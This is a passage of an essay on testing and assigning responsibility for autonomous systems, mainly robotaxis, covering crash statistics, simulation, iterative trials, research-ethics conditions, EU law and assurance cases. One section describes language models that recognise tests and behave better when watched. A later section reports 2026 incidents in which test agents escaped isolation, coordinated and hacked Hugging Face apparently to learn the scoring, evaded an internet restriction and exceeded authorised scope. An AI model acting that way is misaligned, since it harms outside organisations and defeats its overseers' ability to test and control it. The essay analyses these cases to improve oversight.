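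A statistical limit applies only to conditions like those of the test. Waymo's comparison covers surface streets in cities with little snow, so it provides no direct evidence about freeways or blizzards. Quartz (2026) notes that the cars drive only on urban roads mapped in advance. Teoh and colleagues caution that their findings may not apply to places where Waymo does not yet operate.

The limit also assumes that failures are independent, which is doubtful for cars that share software. A thousand cars driving through the same dry month cover many miles but provide no evidence about how they handle storms. Similarly, a single power outage could make all of them fail at once. For such hazards, the number of storms or outages the fleet has driven through matters more than its mileage.

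Rare events may also account for most of the harm. Suppose a fleet's ordinary crashes kill 0.5 people per 100 million miles, less than half the human rate, but a hidden fault also causes a disaster once in a billion miles on average, killing 20 people each time. The fault adds two deaths per 100 million miles, which makes the fleet more than twice as deadly as human drivers. But there is a 76 per cent chance that no such disaster will occur during a test of 275 million miles, so testers would probably see only the ordinary crashes and conclude that the fleet was safe.

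### Updates

Waymo's 271.3 million miles come from many versions of its software. Waymo combines the miles because dividing them by version would leave too few crashes to analyse, and notes that researchers do the same when they assess other safety technology. This is reasonable for estimating what the service as a whole has achieved, but less useful for judging the version its cars will run next.

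The company drove about 100 million miles in the first half of 2026. If it replaced its software every two months, each version would drive about 34 million miles at that pace. Even if nobody died, the upper limit on that version's death rate would be about nine per 100 million miles, eight times the figure Kalra and Paddock used for human drivers. If an update made serious crashes five times as common as they have been so far, that version would have about two on average, with a 16 per cent chance of none.

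The recent figures are nevertheless encouraging. Waymo's results to December 2025 and to June 2026 both imply about three crashes with serious injury or death. Waymo apparently had no such crashes between those dates, over a distance in which human drivers would have had about 20. Waymo's count could still rise, because the company leaves out cases for which it has not yet obtained a police report.

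Updates can also make a system harder to understand. Hatherley (2025), in *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making*, uses the term "update opacity" for when users cannot understand how or why an update has changed a system's reasoning or behaviour. He imagines a doctor who enters a patient's details into a diagnostic program, then enters the same details for another patient after an update and receives a different diagnosis. The newer diagnosis may not be better, because training on additional data sometimes makes a system less accurate. Such training may also improve results on average while making them worse for some group of patients.

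People who work with a system learn when to rely on it, and an update can make that knowledge outdated. Hatherley cites experiments in which the joint performance of people and a program dropped sharply after an update and recovered only as the people adjusted. A pedestrian who has learned how robotaxis behave at her local crossing is in a similar position, except that she may not have been told about the update.

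Hatherley considers several remedies, such as explaining how the new version's reasoning differs from the old one's, or designing updates to preserve behaviour that users rely on. He finds that each has risks or significant limitations. For a car, engineers can rerun old tests and compare the two versions' manoeuvres. This shows what changed in the situations they have recorded, but an update may also change how the car behaves in others.

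### Simulation

Simulated miles are cheap, and a simulator can repeat dangerous situations without endangering anyone. It is hard to estimate a real crash rate from a fixed list of scenarios, because the list does not show how often each scenario occurs. *TeraSim* (2025) instead generates continuous traffic modelled on natural driving. In about 6,000 test runs, the planning module of Autoware Universe, an open-source driving system, crashed 4.16 times per thousand miles, roughly 2,000 times as often as an average human driver.

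Such a result can expose a bad planner, but a good result would not show that the whole car was safe. In this test the simulator gave the planner perfect information about traffic lights and surrounding objects. A planner tested this way would never receive the changing labels that contributed to Elaine Herzberg's death in Tempe. The failure rate on the road is

λ(road) = λ(represented) + λ(missing),

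where the first term covers failures that the simulator can reproduce and the second covers the rest. A billion clean miles in an accurate simulator would reduce the limit on the first term to three failures per billion miles. They would set no limit on the second, which depends on what the simulator's makers left out.

Engineers can reduce this problem by basing simulations on real events. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation and replaced the drivers involved with its software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82 per cent when it replaced the driver who had to respond. This evidence is useful while there are too few real deaths to compare. But the set contains only crashes that human drivers had, so engineers cannot use it to estimate how often the software would cause a crash that a person would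 not.

### Language models that recognise tests

Developers can test a language-model agent far more easily than a car, since they can run thousands of copies through a task in a day. But the results are a good guide to ordinary use only if the agent behaves the same way in both settings. During 2025 and 2026, developers and outside evaluators reported that some advanced models can often tell test material from genuine use, and sometimes write in their reasoning that they are probably being tested. In some experiments, models misbehaved less often when they recognised a test. Researchers also found that suppressing the internal activity associated with this recognition could make a model misbehave more. The effect varies between models and tests, and a model that recognises a test doesn't always change its behaviour.

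Suppose an agent recognises a proportion r of tests and always behaves well in those, but misbehaves in a proportion f of real tasks. It will misbehave in (1 − r)f of the tests. If it completes 3,000 tests without misbehaving, the developers can conclude only that (1 − r)f is below about 0.1 per cent. If r is 90 per cent, the agent could still misbehave in 1 per cent of real tasks. If it recognises every test, the results set no limit on f, and running more of the same tests would not help.

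Developers also cannot easily measure r, because a model may recognise a test without mentioning it in its reasoning. They can make tests more realistic by building them from records of genuine tasks, but these tests still leave out attackers, who search for requests that make an agent fail. Monitoring real use would capture both ordinary requests and attacks, but only once the agent's mistakes can affect people.

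## Iterative testing among people and when it is permissible

Héder thinks designers should find out whether the people around a machine can tell what it is about to do, which counting its failures does not show. He suggests that, instead of adding ever more detail to a design, they "test systems with human participation" over many rounds to see which ones users feel they can predict.

Héder models his proposal on how people come to trust one another. We often feel that someone is reliable and safe to be near but can't write down exactly why. Similarly, a pedestrian may learn to tell whether a car will stop by how early it slows. Tests with people draw on this tacit knowledge, which a written specification leaves out. But he doesn't specify whether "users" include pedestrians as well as passengers, how to measure a feeling of predictability, or what result would be good enough to release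 a car.

### What running the machine reveals

An experiment with small wheeled robots shows how building a system can expose a gap in an ethical rule. In *Towards an Ethical Robot*, Winfield, Blum and Liu (2014) gave one robot a simulator of itself and its surroundings. Every half second, the simulator could test about 30 possible next moves, looking ten seconds ahead, and estimate how dangerous each would be for the robot and for anyone nearby. The robot's rule was to choose the move least dangerous for the human or, if all moves left the human equally safe, one that was safe for itself.

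Suppose a person is walking towards a hole, and danger is scored from 0 (safe) to 10 (fatal). If the robot stands still, its own danger is 0 and the person's is 10. Under the rule, the robot instead steers into her path and risks a low-speed collision, which scores 4 for each of them.

The team used other robots in place of people, and the hole existed only in software. On its own, the ethical robot avoided the hole every time. When a second robot headed for the hole, the ethical robot always intercepted it. The team then sent two robots towards the hole from equal distances. *On internal models, part 2* (Winfield, 2014) reports that in 33 runs, the ethical robot rescued one robot 16 times, both 3 times and neither 14 times. It had enough time to save at least one, but the videos showed that it sometimes set off towards one robot, detected the danger to the other, turned, and arrived too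 late for either.

The simulator started from scratch every half second, so the robot could abandon a rescue it had begun. Starting over had helped in the earlier trial because it corrected errors in the previous forecast.

A careful reader of the rule could have noticed that it doesn't settle ties, and the team designed the third trial to create one. It would have been much harder to foresee that hesitation would ruin 14 runs, or that small differences in timing and starting position would settle the tie in most of the others. Winfield and colleagues call the outcome surprising. With only 33 runs, the robot's true rate of total failure could plausibly be anywhere from 27 to 59 per cent, but one video of a failed rescue was enough to identify the cause.

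The team could easily have added a rule for ties but chose not to, because they thought such a rule should have an ethical basis, not an engineering one. The robot could save whoever is nearest, whoever it detects first, or someone chosen at random. Any of these rules would end the hesitation, but each would treat the people in danger differently. The test revealed a moral question that the original rule left unanswered, which supports Héder's claim that running the machine shows designers what they need to decide.

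However, the experiment tested less than his proposal requires. A tracking system gave the robot the location of everything, so perception could hardly go wrong. No people took part, so the results can't show whether anyone would have predicted the robot's behaviour.

### A cycle of tests

Developers who want to test a car among people can start where a failure would hurt nobody, and let more people near the car as the evidence improves. This is one possible sequence for a car that has to give way at crossings.

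| Stage | Who could get hurt | What it can reveal | A reason to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Nobody | Faults in situations the simulator can represent | The new version gives way less often than the old one |
| Closed track | Staff and volunteers | Faults in sensors, brakes and timing | The car fails to stop when volunteers were sure it would |
| Supervised road trial | The operator and anyone nearby | How the public responds to the car | The operator prevents a collision with someone the car had not detected |
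| Limited service | Passengers and people in one district | Problems that arise without an operator | A fault recurs after engineers thought they had corrected it |
| Expansion | People in new places | Faults that depend on local conditions, and very rare ones | The failure rate is clearly higher than in the first district |

A closed track tests a vehicle with real brakes in real rain, but volunteers there know they are in a test and probably pay more attention than someone walking home. The vehicle meets pedestrians who are looking at their phones only on a public road. A supervised trial there protects them only if the operator is watching, and Uber's operator in Tempe was not. Track tests should therefore also check whether operators notice a fault in time.

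When a test reveals a fault, engineers change the car and repeat the earlier stages that the change could affect. A new brake setting may need retesting only on the track, but a retrained perception network could behave differently anywhere, so it should go back to simulation. Winfield and Jirotka (2018) point out in *Ethical governance is essential to building trust in robotics and artificial intelligence* that current verification methods typically assume a system will never change its behaviour.

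Developers should decide what would make them stop before the tests begin, because a company with a service to run will be tempted to interpret doubtful evidence in its own favour. Even a simple criterion involves a trade-off. Suppose the developers tolerate at most one failure to give way in 1,000 crossings, and stop if the car fails even once in 3,000. A car that only just breaches the limit has a 5 per cent chance of passing, but a car that fails a tenth as often as the limit allows has a 26 per cent chance of being rejected. If they extend the test to about 4,740 crossings and allow one failure, the first car still has a 5 per cent chance of passing, while the safer car's chance of rejection falls to 8 per cent. However, the longer test exposes more pedestrians.

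Waymo's experience with school buses shows why a criterion for repeated faults is useful. The Austin school district asked Waymo to suspend its service while children were travelling to and from school, and Waymo refused. If the company had agreed beforehand to do this after a repeated violation, the district would not have had to ask.

The larger the fleet, the more harm a fault does before anyone corrects it. Suppose each car meets 100 waiting pedestrians a day, and an update makes it ignore one in 1,000. If the company needs a week to notice and withdraw the update, a fleet of ten cars will have ignored 7 pedestrians and a fleet of 3,000 will have ignored 2,100. This is a strong reason to start small. But a fault that occurs once in a million encounters would appear only about every 1,000 days in the small fleet, compared with every three or four days in the large one. Some faults will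 therefore appear only after the service has expanded, so the company still needs to be able to withdraw an update quickly then.

### Feeling able to predict a machine

People can feel sure about what a machine will do and be wrong. In *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018), Trent Victor and colleagues reported test-track experiments in which drivers supervised a car that steered and braked for itself very reliably for half an hour. The vehicle in front then moved out of the lane, revealing a stationary car or a rubbish bag, and the automated car did not respond. Of 76 drivers, 21 crashed while looking straight at the obstacle, despite reminders to supervise the car or explicit instructions about its limits. Victor and colleagues concluded that seeing a hazard isn't enough if drivers don't realise they need to act.

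Half an hour of good driving was evidence that the car was reliable in ordinary conditions. The drivers who crashed apparently relied on that evidence in a situation where it did not apply. People who take part in Héder's tests could make the same mistake, especially if most rounds go well.

A similar problem arises with language models. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (2024), Keyon Vafa, Ashesh Rambachan and Sendhil Mullainathan collected about 19,000 examples of how people revise their expectations of a model after seeing it answer a question. When mistakes had serious consequences, more capable models could do worse than less capable ones on the questions people chose to give them, because an impressive answer led people to trust the model with questions it got wrong.

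Explanations may increase people's confidence without improving their forecasts of what a model will do. In *Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020), Peter Hase and Mohit Bansal tested several ways of explaining a model's outputs. Participants predicted the outputs, both with explanations and without them, and rated the explanations. The ratings did not predict which explanations helped.

Familiarity may also make people more comfortable with a machine even if the machine is no better. Winfield and Jirotka cite a 2014 European survey in which 82 per cent of people with experience of robots had a positive view of them, compared with 60 per cent of people without it. This may be because people who like robots are more likely to use them. But if experience creates the favourable view, volunteers who return for every round could report that a car is becoming more predictable even though it has not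 changed. Developers can check for this by bringing in new volunteers for each round.

The obvious improvement to Héder's proposal is to ask people for forecasts and score them. Before each trial, a volunteer gives a probability f that the car will stop. The outcome o is 1 if it stops and 0 if it does not. The Brier score, a standard measure of forecasting, is the average of

(f − o)²

over all the trials, and a lower score is better. If the car stops 80 per cent of the time and she always says 95 per cent, her score will be about 0.18. If she always says 80 per cent, it will be 0.16. She need not explain her forecasts, so the test still makes use of the tacit knowledge that interests Héder.

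People can predict a car's behaviour well on average and still miss the cases that matter most. If a car stops 999 times in 1,000, someone who always expects it to stop is almost always right, but she may step in front of it the one time it doesn't. Developers therefore need trials in which they know the car will fail, such as a track test with a blinded sensor, to see whether people notice any warning.

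Pedestrians could perfectly predict a car that never gave way to anyone, so accurate forecasts don't show that a car behaves well. The feeling of predictability matters in its own right, since people who can't tell what a car will do may be frightened or avoid crossing the road. But it reflects only one aspect of ethical behaviour, and designers have to test the others separately.

### The dilemma of control

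Héder's difficulty is a version of an older problem with technology in general. In *The social control of technology*, Collingridge (1980) argued that people cannot predict a technology's social effects early on, when the technology is still easy to change. By the time they discover the bad effects, it is often too much a part of the economy and society for them to control. He called this the "dilemma of control". *Social Control of Technological Risks* explains that control becomes difficult partly because people and institutions adjust their behaviour around a technology and acquire an interest in keeping it.

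For driverless cars, software makes the second part of the dilemma easier to manage. A company can correct thousands of cars with one update, whereas nobody can quickly redesign a motorway network. But people can still come to depend on the service. If a city cut its bus routes because residents had started using robotaxis, suspending the robotaxis would strand some of those residents, so the city would be more reluctant to do it.

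In *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology*, the philosopher van de Poel (2015) describes two ways of dealing with the uncertain effects of a new technology. The first is to anticipate them better, but some surprises will remain, and anticipation can direct attention to dramatic but very unlikely scenarios. His example is "grey goo", in which tiny self-copying robots consume all the matter on the planet. Critics make much the same complaint about trolley cases. The second way is to introduce the technology gradually, monitor what happens and use the results to improve it. Van de Poel traces this idea to the philosopher Karl Popper, who wanted to reform society in small steps, and the political scientist Charles Lindblom, who thought that planners usually have to learn by trial and error.

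Van de Poel calls a technology experimental if people have too little experience of operating it to assess its risks and benefits straightforwardly. Introducing such a technology is an experiment on society, even if nobody calls it one. A bridge of a familiar design would not be experimental. His examples of technologies with uncertain effects include driverless cars, although he was writing long before Waymo's fleet had driven hundreds of millions of miles. A technology can also remain experimental in only some respects. He observes that nuclear power is no longer experimental in some ways, but that half a century of experience is very little when waste has to remain safe for up to 10,000 years. By the same reasoning, robotaxis may still be experimental in snow even if they no longer are on dry city streets.

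### Conditions for experimenting on society

Van de Poel derives 16 conditions for acceptable experiments of this kind from four principles of medical ethics. To find out how doctors and scientists already apply those principles, he went through three codes for research on human subjects, including the Nuremberg Code, and adapted their requirements to technology. His conditions are:

- **Avoiding harm.** The experimenters have no other reasonable way to learn about the risks and benefits. They monitor the experiment while respecting privacy, and are able and willing to change or stop it. They contain risks as far as is reasonable, increase the scale deliberately, keep the arrangements flexible so that society does not become locked in, and do not undermine society's resilience.
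- **Doing good.** It is reasonable to expect social benefits, and everyone knows who is responsible for running, monitoring and stopping the experiment.
- **Respecting autonomy.** The subjects are informed, democratically legitimate bodies approve the experiment, and the subjects can influence it and withdraw from it.
- **Justice.** Vulnerable people stay out of the experiment, receive extra protection or benefit particularly from the technology. Hazards and benefits are fairly distributed, and harm is reversible or, failing that, the victims receive compensation.

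Individual consent is missing from the list. Mike Martin and Roland Schinzinger, who wrote a textbook on engineering ethics, proposed it as the main principle for social experiments. Van de Poel objects that experimenters often can't identify everyone a technology might affect. Even if they could, requiring each person's consent would give everyone a veto, however large the benefits to others. And people can't give informed consent to risks nobody yet knows about.

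Martin and Schinzinger tried to avoid the first difficulty by letting a representative group consent on behalf of people in a similar position. Van de Poel replies that if the group has to be unanimous, each member has a veto again, and if a majority is enough, it is doubtful whether the group's approval is still informed consent. He prefers to require democratic approval openly. Because a majority might impose unacceptable sacrifices on a few people, he adds the conditions on influence, withdrawal and justice.

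### Bystanders on public roads

Passengers in a robotaxi have chosen to ride in it and can take something else, but bystanders on a public road have not chosen to take part. Uber's test in Tempe met some of van de Poel's conditions. The company limited its routes and speeds, and it recorded enough data for investigators to work out what had gone wrong. But Elaine Herzberg, the pedestrian killed in the test, was an experimental subject with no practical way of withdrawing, since she could not easily have avoided every street on which Uber tested. Her death was also irreversible, and she could not be compensated for it.

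Withdrawal is hardest for people who live where the tests take place. A resident of a robotaxi district could avoid the cars only by staying indoors or moving away. Mollen (2023) discusses a similar problem in live-in laboratories, homes where researchers continually test new technology on the residents and collect data about them. The withdrawal condition is more realistic if it applies to communities. A city or a school district could have the right to ban the cars from certain streets or at certain hours, as the Austin district wanted to do. This would also give residents some of the influence that van de Poel requires.

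Who bears the risk depends on where a company tests. Suppose it runs its early trials in a poor neighbourhood because the streets are quiet, and later charges fares that few people there can afford. The residents would bear the risks of the least tested software and receive little in return. The company could offer them cheap rides, but this would not help a pedestrian who never uses the service. She benefits if the cars prove less likely than human drivers to hit her. That would be a good reason to let the trial continue, but nobody knows at the start whether the cars will be safer for her.

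To learn from an accident, people have to find out why it happened. Winfield and Jirotka propose that every autonomous system carry a recorder, like those on aircraft, to continuously store sensor data and information about the system's internal state. They also suggest that a public body should investigate accidents involving driverless cars, as one does for aircraft. Without such a record, the investigators in Tempe might have blamed only the operator, and other companies could then have repeated the mistake.

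Van de Poel regards his conditions as obligations that hold unless there are stronger moral reasons against them, and says they are not a checklist. This is sensible, because some conditions conflict. Slower expansion, for example, protects bystanders but delays any reduction in crashes. This flexibility also lets companies argue that the expected benefits outweigh whichever condition they have not met, so it matters who judges whether an exception is justified. If the company running the experiment does, the bystanders' protection depends on its goodwill.

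### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, lets developers test AI systems before selling them, either inside or outside a regulatory sandbox. A sandbox is a controlled environment in which a developer works under an authority's supervision for a limited time. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) changed the rules in July 2026, so every member state must now have at least one sandbox, its own or shared, in operation by 2 August 2027. The developer and the authority must agree on a plan that has appropriate safeguards and may include supervised tests in real-world conditions.

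Outside a sandbox, Article 60 of the Act allows real-world tests of many systems that the law classes as high-risk, such as software for selecting job applicants. The developer needs an approved plan, and the test may last no more than six months, extendable once by another six. Participants must give informed consent and can withdraw at any time without giving a reason. Qualified people must oversee the test, and it must be possible to reverse or disregard the system's decisions. After a serious incident, the developer must immediately reduce the danger or suspend the test.

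Cars, aircraft and some other products with their own safety laws come under a different part of the Act. The 2026 changes added *Article 60a*, which lets member states permit real-world tests of these products. A state that does so must adopt a framework and notify the European Commission before putting it into effect. The framework has to require a testing plan agreed with the authorities, clear accountability, and a high level of protection for health, safety and fundamental rights. A document from the Council of the EU names the car industry as one that would benefit from wider testing. The new provisions apply from 2 August 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation extending real-world testing and AI regulatory sandbox*. Most of the Act's requirements for finished high-risk systems will not apply until December 2027 or August 2028.

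These rules match many of van de Poel's conditions, including monitoring, stopping and protection for vulnerable people. But Article 60a adopts most of Article 60's conditions without the one about reversing decisions. The omission is understandable, since nobody can reverse a collision, but it removes a safeguard where harm is hardest to undo. The consent rules also fit road tests poorly. The Act defines the subject of a test as someone who participates in it. If that includes every pedestrian the car passes, a road test could hardly meet the informed consent requirement. If it includes only passengers and volunteers, bystanders have no right to refuse or withdraw, and their protection depends mainly on the framework and the authority that approves the plan.

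### Failures that nobody notices in time

Trial and error works only if people notice the errors and can still correct them. A sufficiently bad failure might leave no chance to do so. This danger is limited for a single car, because the company and the city can still change the software even after a fatal crash. It is more serious for systems that many people depend on or that can act in many places at once.

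In 2026, language-model agents caused harm at a stage of testing that was supposed to be safe. Between 11 and 13 July, agents in an OpenAI test of hacking abilities broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. According to METR, the agents' main aim was apparently to find out how the test was scored.

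Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. According to OpenAI's technical report, OpenAI did not find out until 20 July that its agents were probably responsible. Hugging Face had therefore detected the attack before the people running the test connected it to their agents.

Anthropic had the same problem. On 30 July it disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of three organisations during wrongly configured tests, the earliest in April. In September it disclosed a fourth incident.

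A simulated car can't hit a real person. For an agent that works through software, a test environment may differ from the real world only in what it is connected to, and if the isolation fails, the agent's actions have real effects. The developers had treated these tests as unable to harm anyone outside them. Like a bystander on a road, Hugging Face had not agreed to take part. The EU's rules on real-world testing would have helped little even if they had applied, because they concern tests that a developer knows are taking place outside the laboratory.

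OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had paused part of its training for two weeks, and it kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. On 31 August Anthropic reported that it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. These pauses at least partly met Van de Poel's condition that experimenters be willing to stop, but the companies themselves decided what to pause and when to resume.

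Despite the pauses, there was another failure on 20 September, when an agent in an OpenAI training run got past a restriction on its internet access and sent queries to an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped the run, then announced a much wider pause in training, testing and tool use for its most capable models until it was confident it had better safeguards. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported on 28 September that the company had also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model planned for October, because it did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests.

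These incidents are strong evidence for the first part of the objection, that developers may not notice a failure in time. They are weaker evidence for the second part, because the organisations recovered and the developers were able to change their systems.

Defenders of iterative testing can reply that small, reversible steps are still better than releasing a system untested. If OpenAI had released comparable agents without testing them, they might have caused similar damage for many customers, with no evaluators examining what had happened. The decision about GPT-6.1 Astra is an example of testing that worked, since the company found the fault before the public used the model. This is a convincing case for testing over untested release, but a developer can also wait until it has better containment. The steps also have to be small, and a test with 1,200 agents that can all fail together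 is closer to testing a large fleet of cars than a single car on a closed track.

The number of rounds matters too. If each round of testing has a 0.1 per cent chance of an irreversible failure, the chance of at least one such failure in 100 rounds is nearly 10 per cent. If the developers learn enough to halve the risk after each round, the total never exceeds 0.2 per cent, however many rounds they run. So iteration keeps the total risk low only if the risk per round falls quickly. With cars, each round usually tests a modified version of much the same machine, and engineers can keep the modifications small. AI developers often use the next round to test a more capable model, which may be better at escaping the environment that contained the last one. They can reduce this danger by first testing the containment with a weaker model whose escape would do little damage.

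## What developers owe when they cannot guarantee behaviour

Besides the gap in designers' knowledge, Héder describes a moral gap, in which responsibility seems to fall on designers who could not foresee what the machine would do, because there is no driver. It seems unfair to blame them for something they couldn't have known, but it also seems unfair to tell an injured person that nobody is responsible.

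Imagine a driverless shuttle that runs between a station and a hospital. A man crosses the road carrying a large mirror, tilted so that the shuttle's cameras record a reflection of empty road and its laser and radar pulses bounce off to one side. The shuttle hits him and breaks his leg. Its engineers had tested it beside glass buildings and with people carrying boxes and umbrellas. Suppose no reasonable test programme would have included a mirror held at that angle.

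### The responsibility gap

On the traditional view, a person deserves blame for an outcome only if she controlled the action and knew what it was likely to cause. *Mind the Gaps* (Burton, Habli and colleagues, 2019) traces these conditions to Aristotle and adds that ignorance is no excuse if it comes from negligence.

Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that when a machine learns, there can be nobody who meets the conditions for being responsible for what it does. Vallor and Vierkant (2024), in *Find the Gap*, explain his argument by comparing learning machines with older ones such as the mechanical loom. If a loom injures someone in normal use, and no part has failed unforeseeably, somebody should have predicted or prevented the harm. A learning machine may do something that neither its maker nor its operator could have predicted, even while it works as designed. Matthias thought it would be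 wrong to blame them, yet blaming nobody offends our sense of justice. He called this the responsibility gap.

*The Moral Responsibility Gap and the Increasing Autonomy of Systems* (Porter, Habli and colleagues, 2018) examines how autonomy weakens each condition for moral responsibility. Engineers normally control what a vehicle can do, and a regulator can approve one vehicle and expect the others of the same design to behave the same way. If vehicles keep learning after release, their abilities may change and each copy may come to behave differently. Engineers also know much less about how the vehicle gets from an input to an action. After an accident, they may be unable to tell whether the cause was a design fault or something the vehicle learned wrongly on the road.

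The point about copies hardly applies to a fleet that runs fixed software between updates. The shuttle's developers chose the software it was running when it hit the man, so they had more control than they would have had over the learning machine Porter and colleagues describe. But they could not have known how the shuttle would respond to the mirror, and on Matthias's view nobody deserves blame for the broken leg.

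### Releasing a machine known to be unpredictable

Vallor and Vierkant credit Johannes Himmelreich and Deborah Johnson with an obvious reply, that the developers knew the machine was unpredictable when they released it. The shuttle's engineers could foresee that something would eventually hide a pedestrian from the sensors, even though they could not foresee the mirror. The company could have kept a human driver, so it has to answer for its decision not to.

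A company may have to answer for a decision even if it was right. Suppose minibuses with drivers injure four people per million trips and the shuttle injures one. Refusing to run the shuttle would then have left more people hurt. The company could justify its decision to the man with the broken leg, but he would have been injured while others got most of the benefit. It would owe him an explanation, compensation and an effort to prevent similar accidents, even though it had done nothing blameworthy. If the company had no good evidence that the shuttle was safer, its ignorance would be negligent and he could fairly blame it. On this view, blame depends more on what the company knew when it released the shuttle than on the accident.

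Some harms leave no gap in responsibility. The New York Times reported in 2026, in an article that DT Next published as *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*, that two employees had warned OpenAI's executives about poor monitoring of models during tests, months before the company's agents broke into Hugging Face. According to the employees, the executives replied that the tests had to proceed as quickly as possible to keep to the release schedule, and no extra security followed. OpenAI told the newspaper that it took such concerns seriously. If the employees' account is right, people with the power to act had been warned, and they are responsible even though nobody could have predicted exactly what the agents would do.

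### Who faces the injured person

Vallor and Vierkant doubt that missing knowledge and control are the real problem, because people lack them too. They cite psychological research suggesting that hunger, tiredness and unconscious bias affect our decisions, and that we often make up our reasons afterwards. They acknowledge that researchers dispute some of these findings, but their main example doesn't depend on them. In it, a doctor misses a diagnosis, leaving her patient permanently disabled, and cannot explain why, even in hindsight. She may not deserve blame, but nobody doubts that she has to answer to the patient.

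Now suppose an autonomous system makes the same mistake. The only medical professional involved checks samples of its results, alongside engineers and data scientists who have never met the patient. Neither the patient nor the team can tell who should answer for the error. Vallor and Vierkant then imagine that one doctor invented, built and runs the system alone. She understands the error no better than the team did, but she is clearly the one who must answer for it.

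The system is equally opaque in both versions, but the number of people sharing the work differs. Vallor and Vierkant conclude that responsibility breaks down when nobody involved has a relationship of trust with the person harmed or has to face that person's anger. They call this the vulnerability gap. It matters to them because they see holding people responsible as a way to make them more careful. A doctor who has faced a patient she harmed, for example, may ask a colleague to check her next uncertain diagnosis.

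Vallor and Vierkant's argument explains well what the man with the mirror is missing. A bus driver who hit him might have been blameless, but she would have had to face him and would probably have driven differently afterwards. The shuttle's operator may only send him a letter from its insurer. But knowledge and control still matter under their argument, and they accept that autonomous systems make the problems with both worse.

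The company could appoint someone to meet anyone the shuttle injures, but another of Vallor and Vierkant's examples shows how this could fail. An airline's desk agent has to face stranded passengers but can do almost nothing to help, because automated systems now decide how to rebook them. The passengers' anger doesn't help them and is unfair to the agent. The shuttle company's representative would therefore need the authority to suspend the service.

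### Paying for unforeseen harm

The injured man needs to pay his medical bills even if philosophers have not yet agreed who is to blame. Burton and colleagues examined how he might recover his losses under English law as it stood in 2019. Under vicarious liability, an employer generally has to pay when an employee's negligence at work injures someone, even if the employer did nothing wrong. A machine is not a legal person and cannot commit a legal wrong, so a company that replaces its drivers with software removes this route to compensation.

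The victim could sue the manufacturer for negligence, but would have to prove that the manufacturer should have foreseen the danger. Under the Consumer Protection Act 1987, the victim would not have to prove fault, only that the product was defective, but software supplied over the internet might not count as a product. The manufacturer would also have a defence if the defect arose after the sale, or if nobody could have been expected to discover it given the scientific knowledge of the time. This last defence comes close to describing a harm that no reasonable test would have found.

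Parliament made the insurers of automated vehicles liable in 2018, but that law did not cover other machines, so someone hit by a delivery robot in a hospital corridor would still face the difficulties above. Burton and colleagues propose treating an autonomous system as if it were an employee, solely to make its user liable. Otherwise, they argue, the law gives companies a reason to replace workers with machines even when the machines are more dangerous. A court would then have to decide what counts as negligence by a machine. If it asked what a careful human driver would have done, the man with the mirror might win because a driver would have noticed his legs underneath it, but he might lose if the mirror had hidden him completely.

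### The assurance case

If blame depends on what a company knew when it released a machine, others need to be able to examine the company's reasons for releasing it. An assurance case sets out those reasons as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptable for a stated use. When the subject is safety, engineers call it a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) notes that safety-critical industries have long used them, and according to Burton and colleagues, the international car-safety standard ISO 26262 requires one.

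In a good assurance case, the developer states its remaining doubts and the conditions under which it would withdraw the system. It doesn't promise that nothing will go wrong. A very short case for the shuttle might look like this.

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | On its two-mile route, at up to 12 mph, in daylight and without ice, the shuttle injures people no more often than the minibus it replaces. |
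| Argument | It detects people in time to stop, and a simpler controller brakes if the main software does not. |
| Evidence | It gave way at all 3,000 test crossings where someone was waiting. Engineers have proved that the simpler controller stops in time on a wet road, provided it detects the person. |
| Doubts | Few wheelchair users took part in the tests. Something might hide a person from every sensor at once. |
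| Withdrawal | The service stops after any collision with a person, or a second failure to give way, until engineers find and correct the cause. |

A reviewer can see that the evidence is too weak for the claim. The clean record at crossings supports a failure rate below about one in 1,000. If 50 people a day wait at crossings for the shuttle to yield, it could still fail to yield to one of them every 20 days. Most would probably step back unhurt, but the developer has no evidence about how many. The reviewer could ask for a lower speed, a more modest claim or a longer test. After 30,000 crossings without a failure, the upper limit would fall to about one failure every 200 days.

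This assurance case would not have prevented the accident with the mirror. But the developer had admitted that something might defeat every sensor, and had promised to stop the service after a collision. The injured man could check whether the developer had collected the evidence it cited and whether it had stopped the service as promised.

Developers also have to revise the safety case when experience contradicts it. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes failures that the company's existing tests had missed and that it noticed while staff were using a model built for long tasks. The company paused access, built new tests from the failures and improved its monitoring before restoring limited access. Burton and colleagues expect a first safety case to be wrong about some of what happens in operation, and suggest keeping it up to date with data from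 the working system.

### What a safety case leaves open

A safety case has to justify the remaining risk, but evidence alone cannot determine how much risk is acceptable. The shuttle's developer chose to compare the shuttle with a minibus. People who live along the route might insist that it be much safer than a minibus, or at least as safe for wheelchair users as for everyone else. Burton and colleagues found no consensus on what would make a safety case for highly automated driving compelling.

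Burton and colleagues also identify a "semantic gap" between what designers intend and what they manage to specify. For example, a human driver will cross a solid line to get round an obstacle, and drivers behind may expect it. A car that never crosses the line could cause a rear-end collision, but it is hard to list every occasion on which crossing is reasonable. Developers can train the car on examples instead, but they must then show that it has learned the behaviour they intended. In a hypothetical example from Burton and colleagues, a network gives an object an 83 per cent probability of being a pedestrian in one video frame and 26 per cent in the next, though the two frames look the same to a person. In the second frame, it gives a road sign a higher probability than a pedestrian.

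The shuttle hit the man even though every part worked as its designers intended. When Burton and colleagues were writing, ISO 26262 covered only hazards caused by malfunctions. Another standard addressed harm from systems that work as intended, but it focused on driver assistance.

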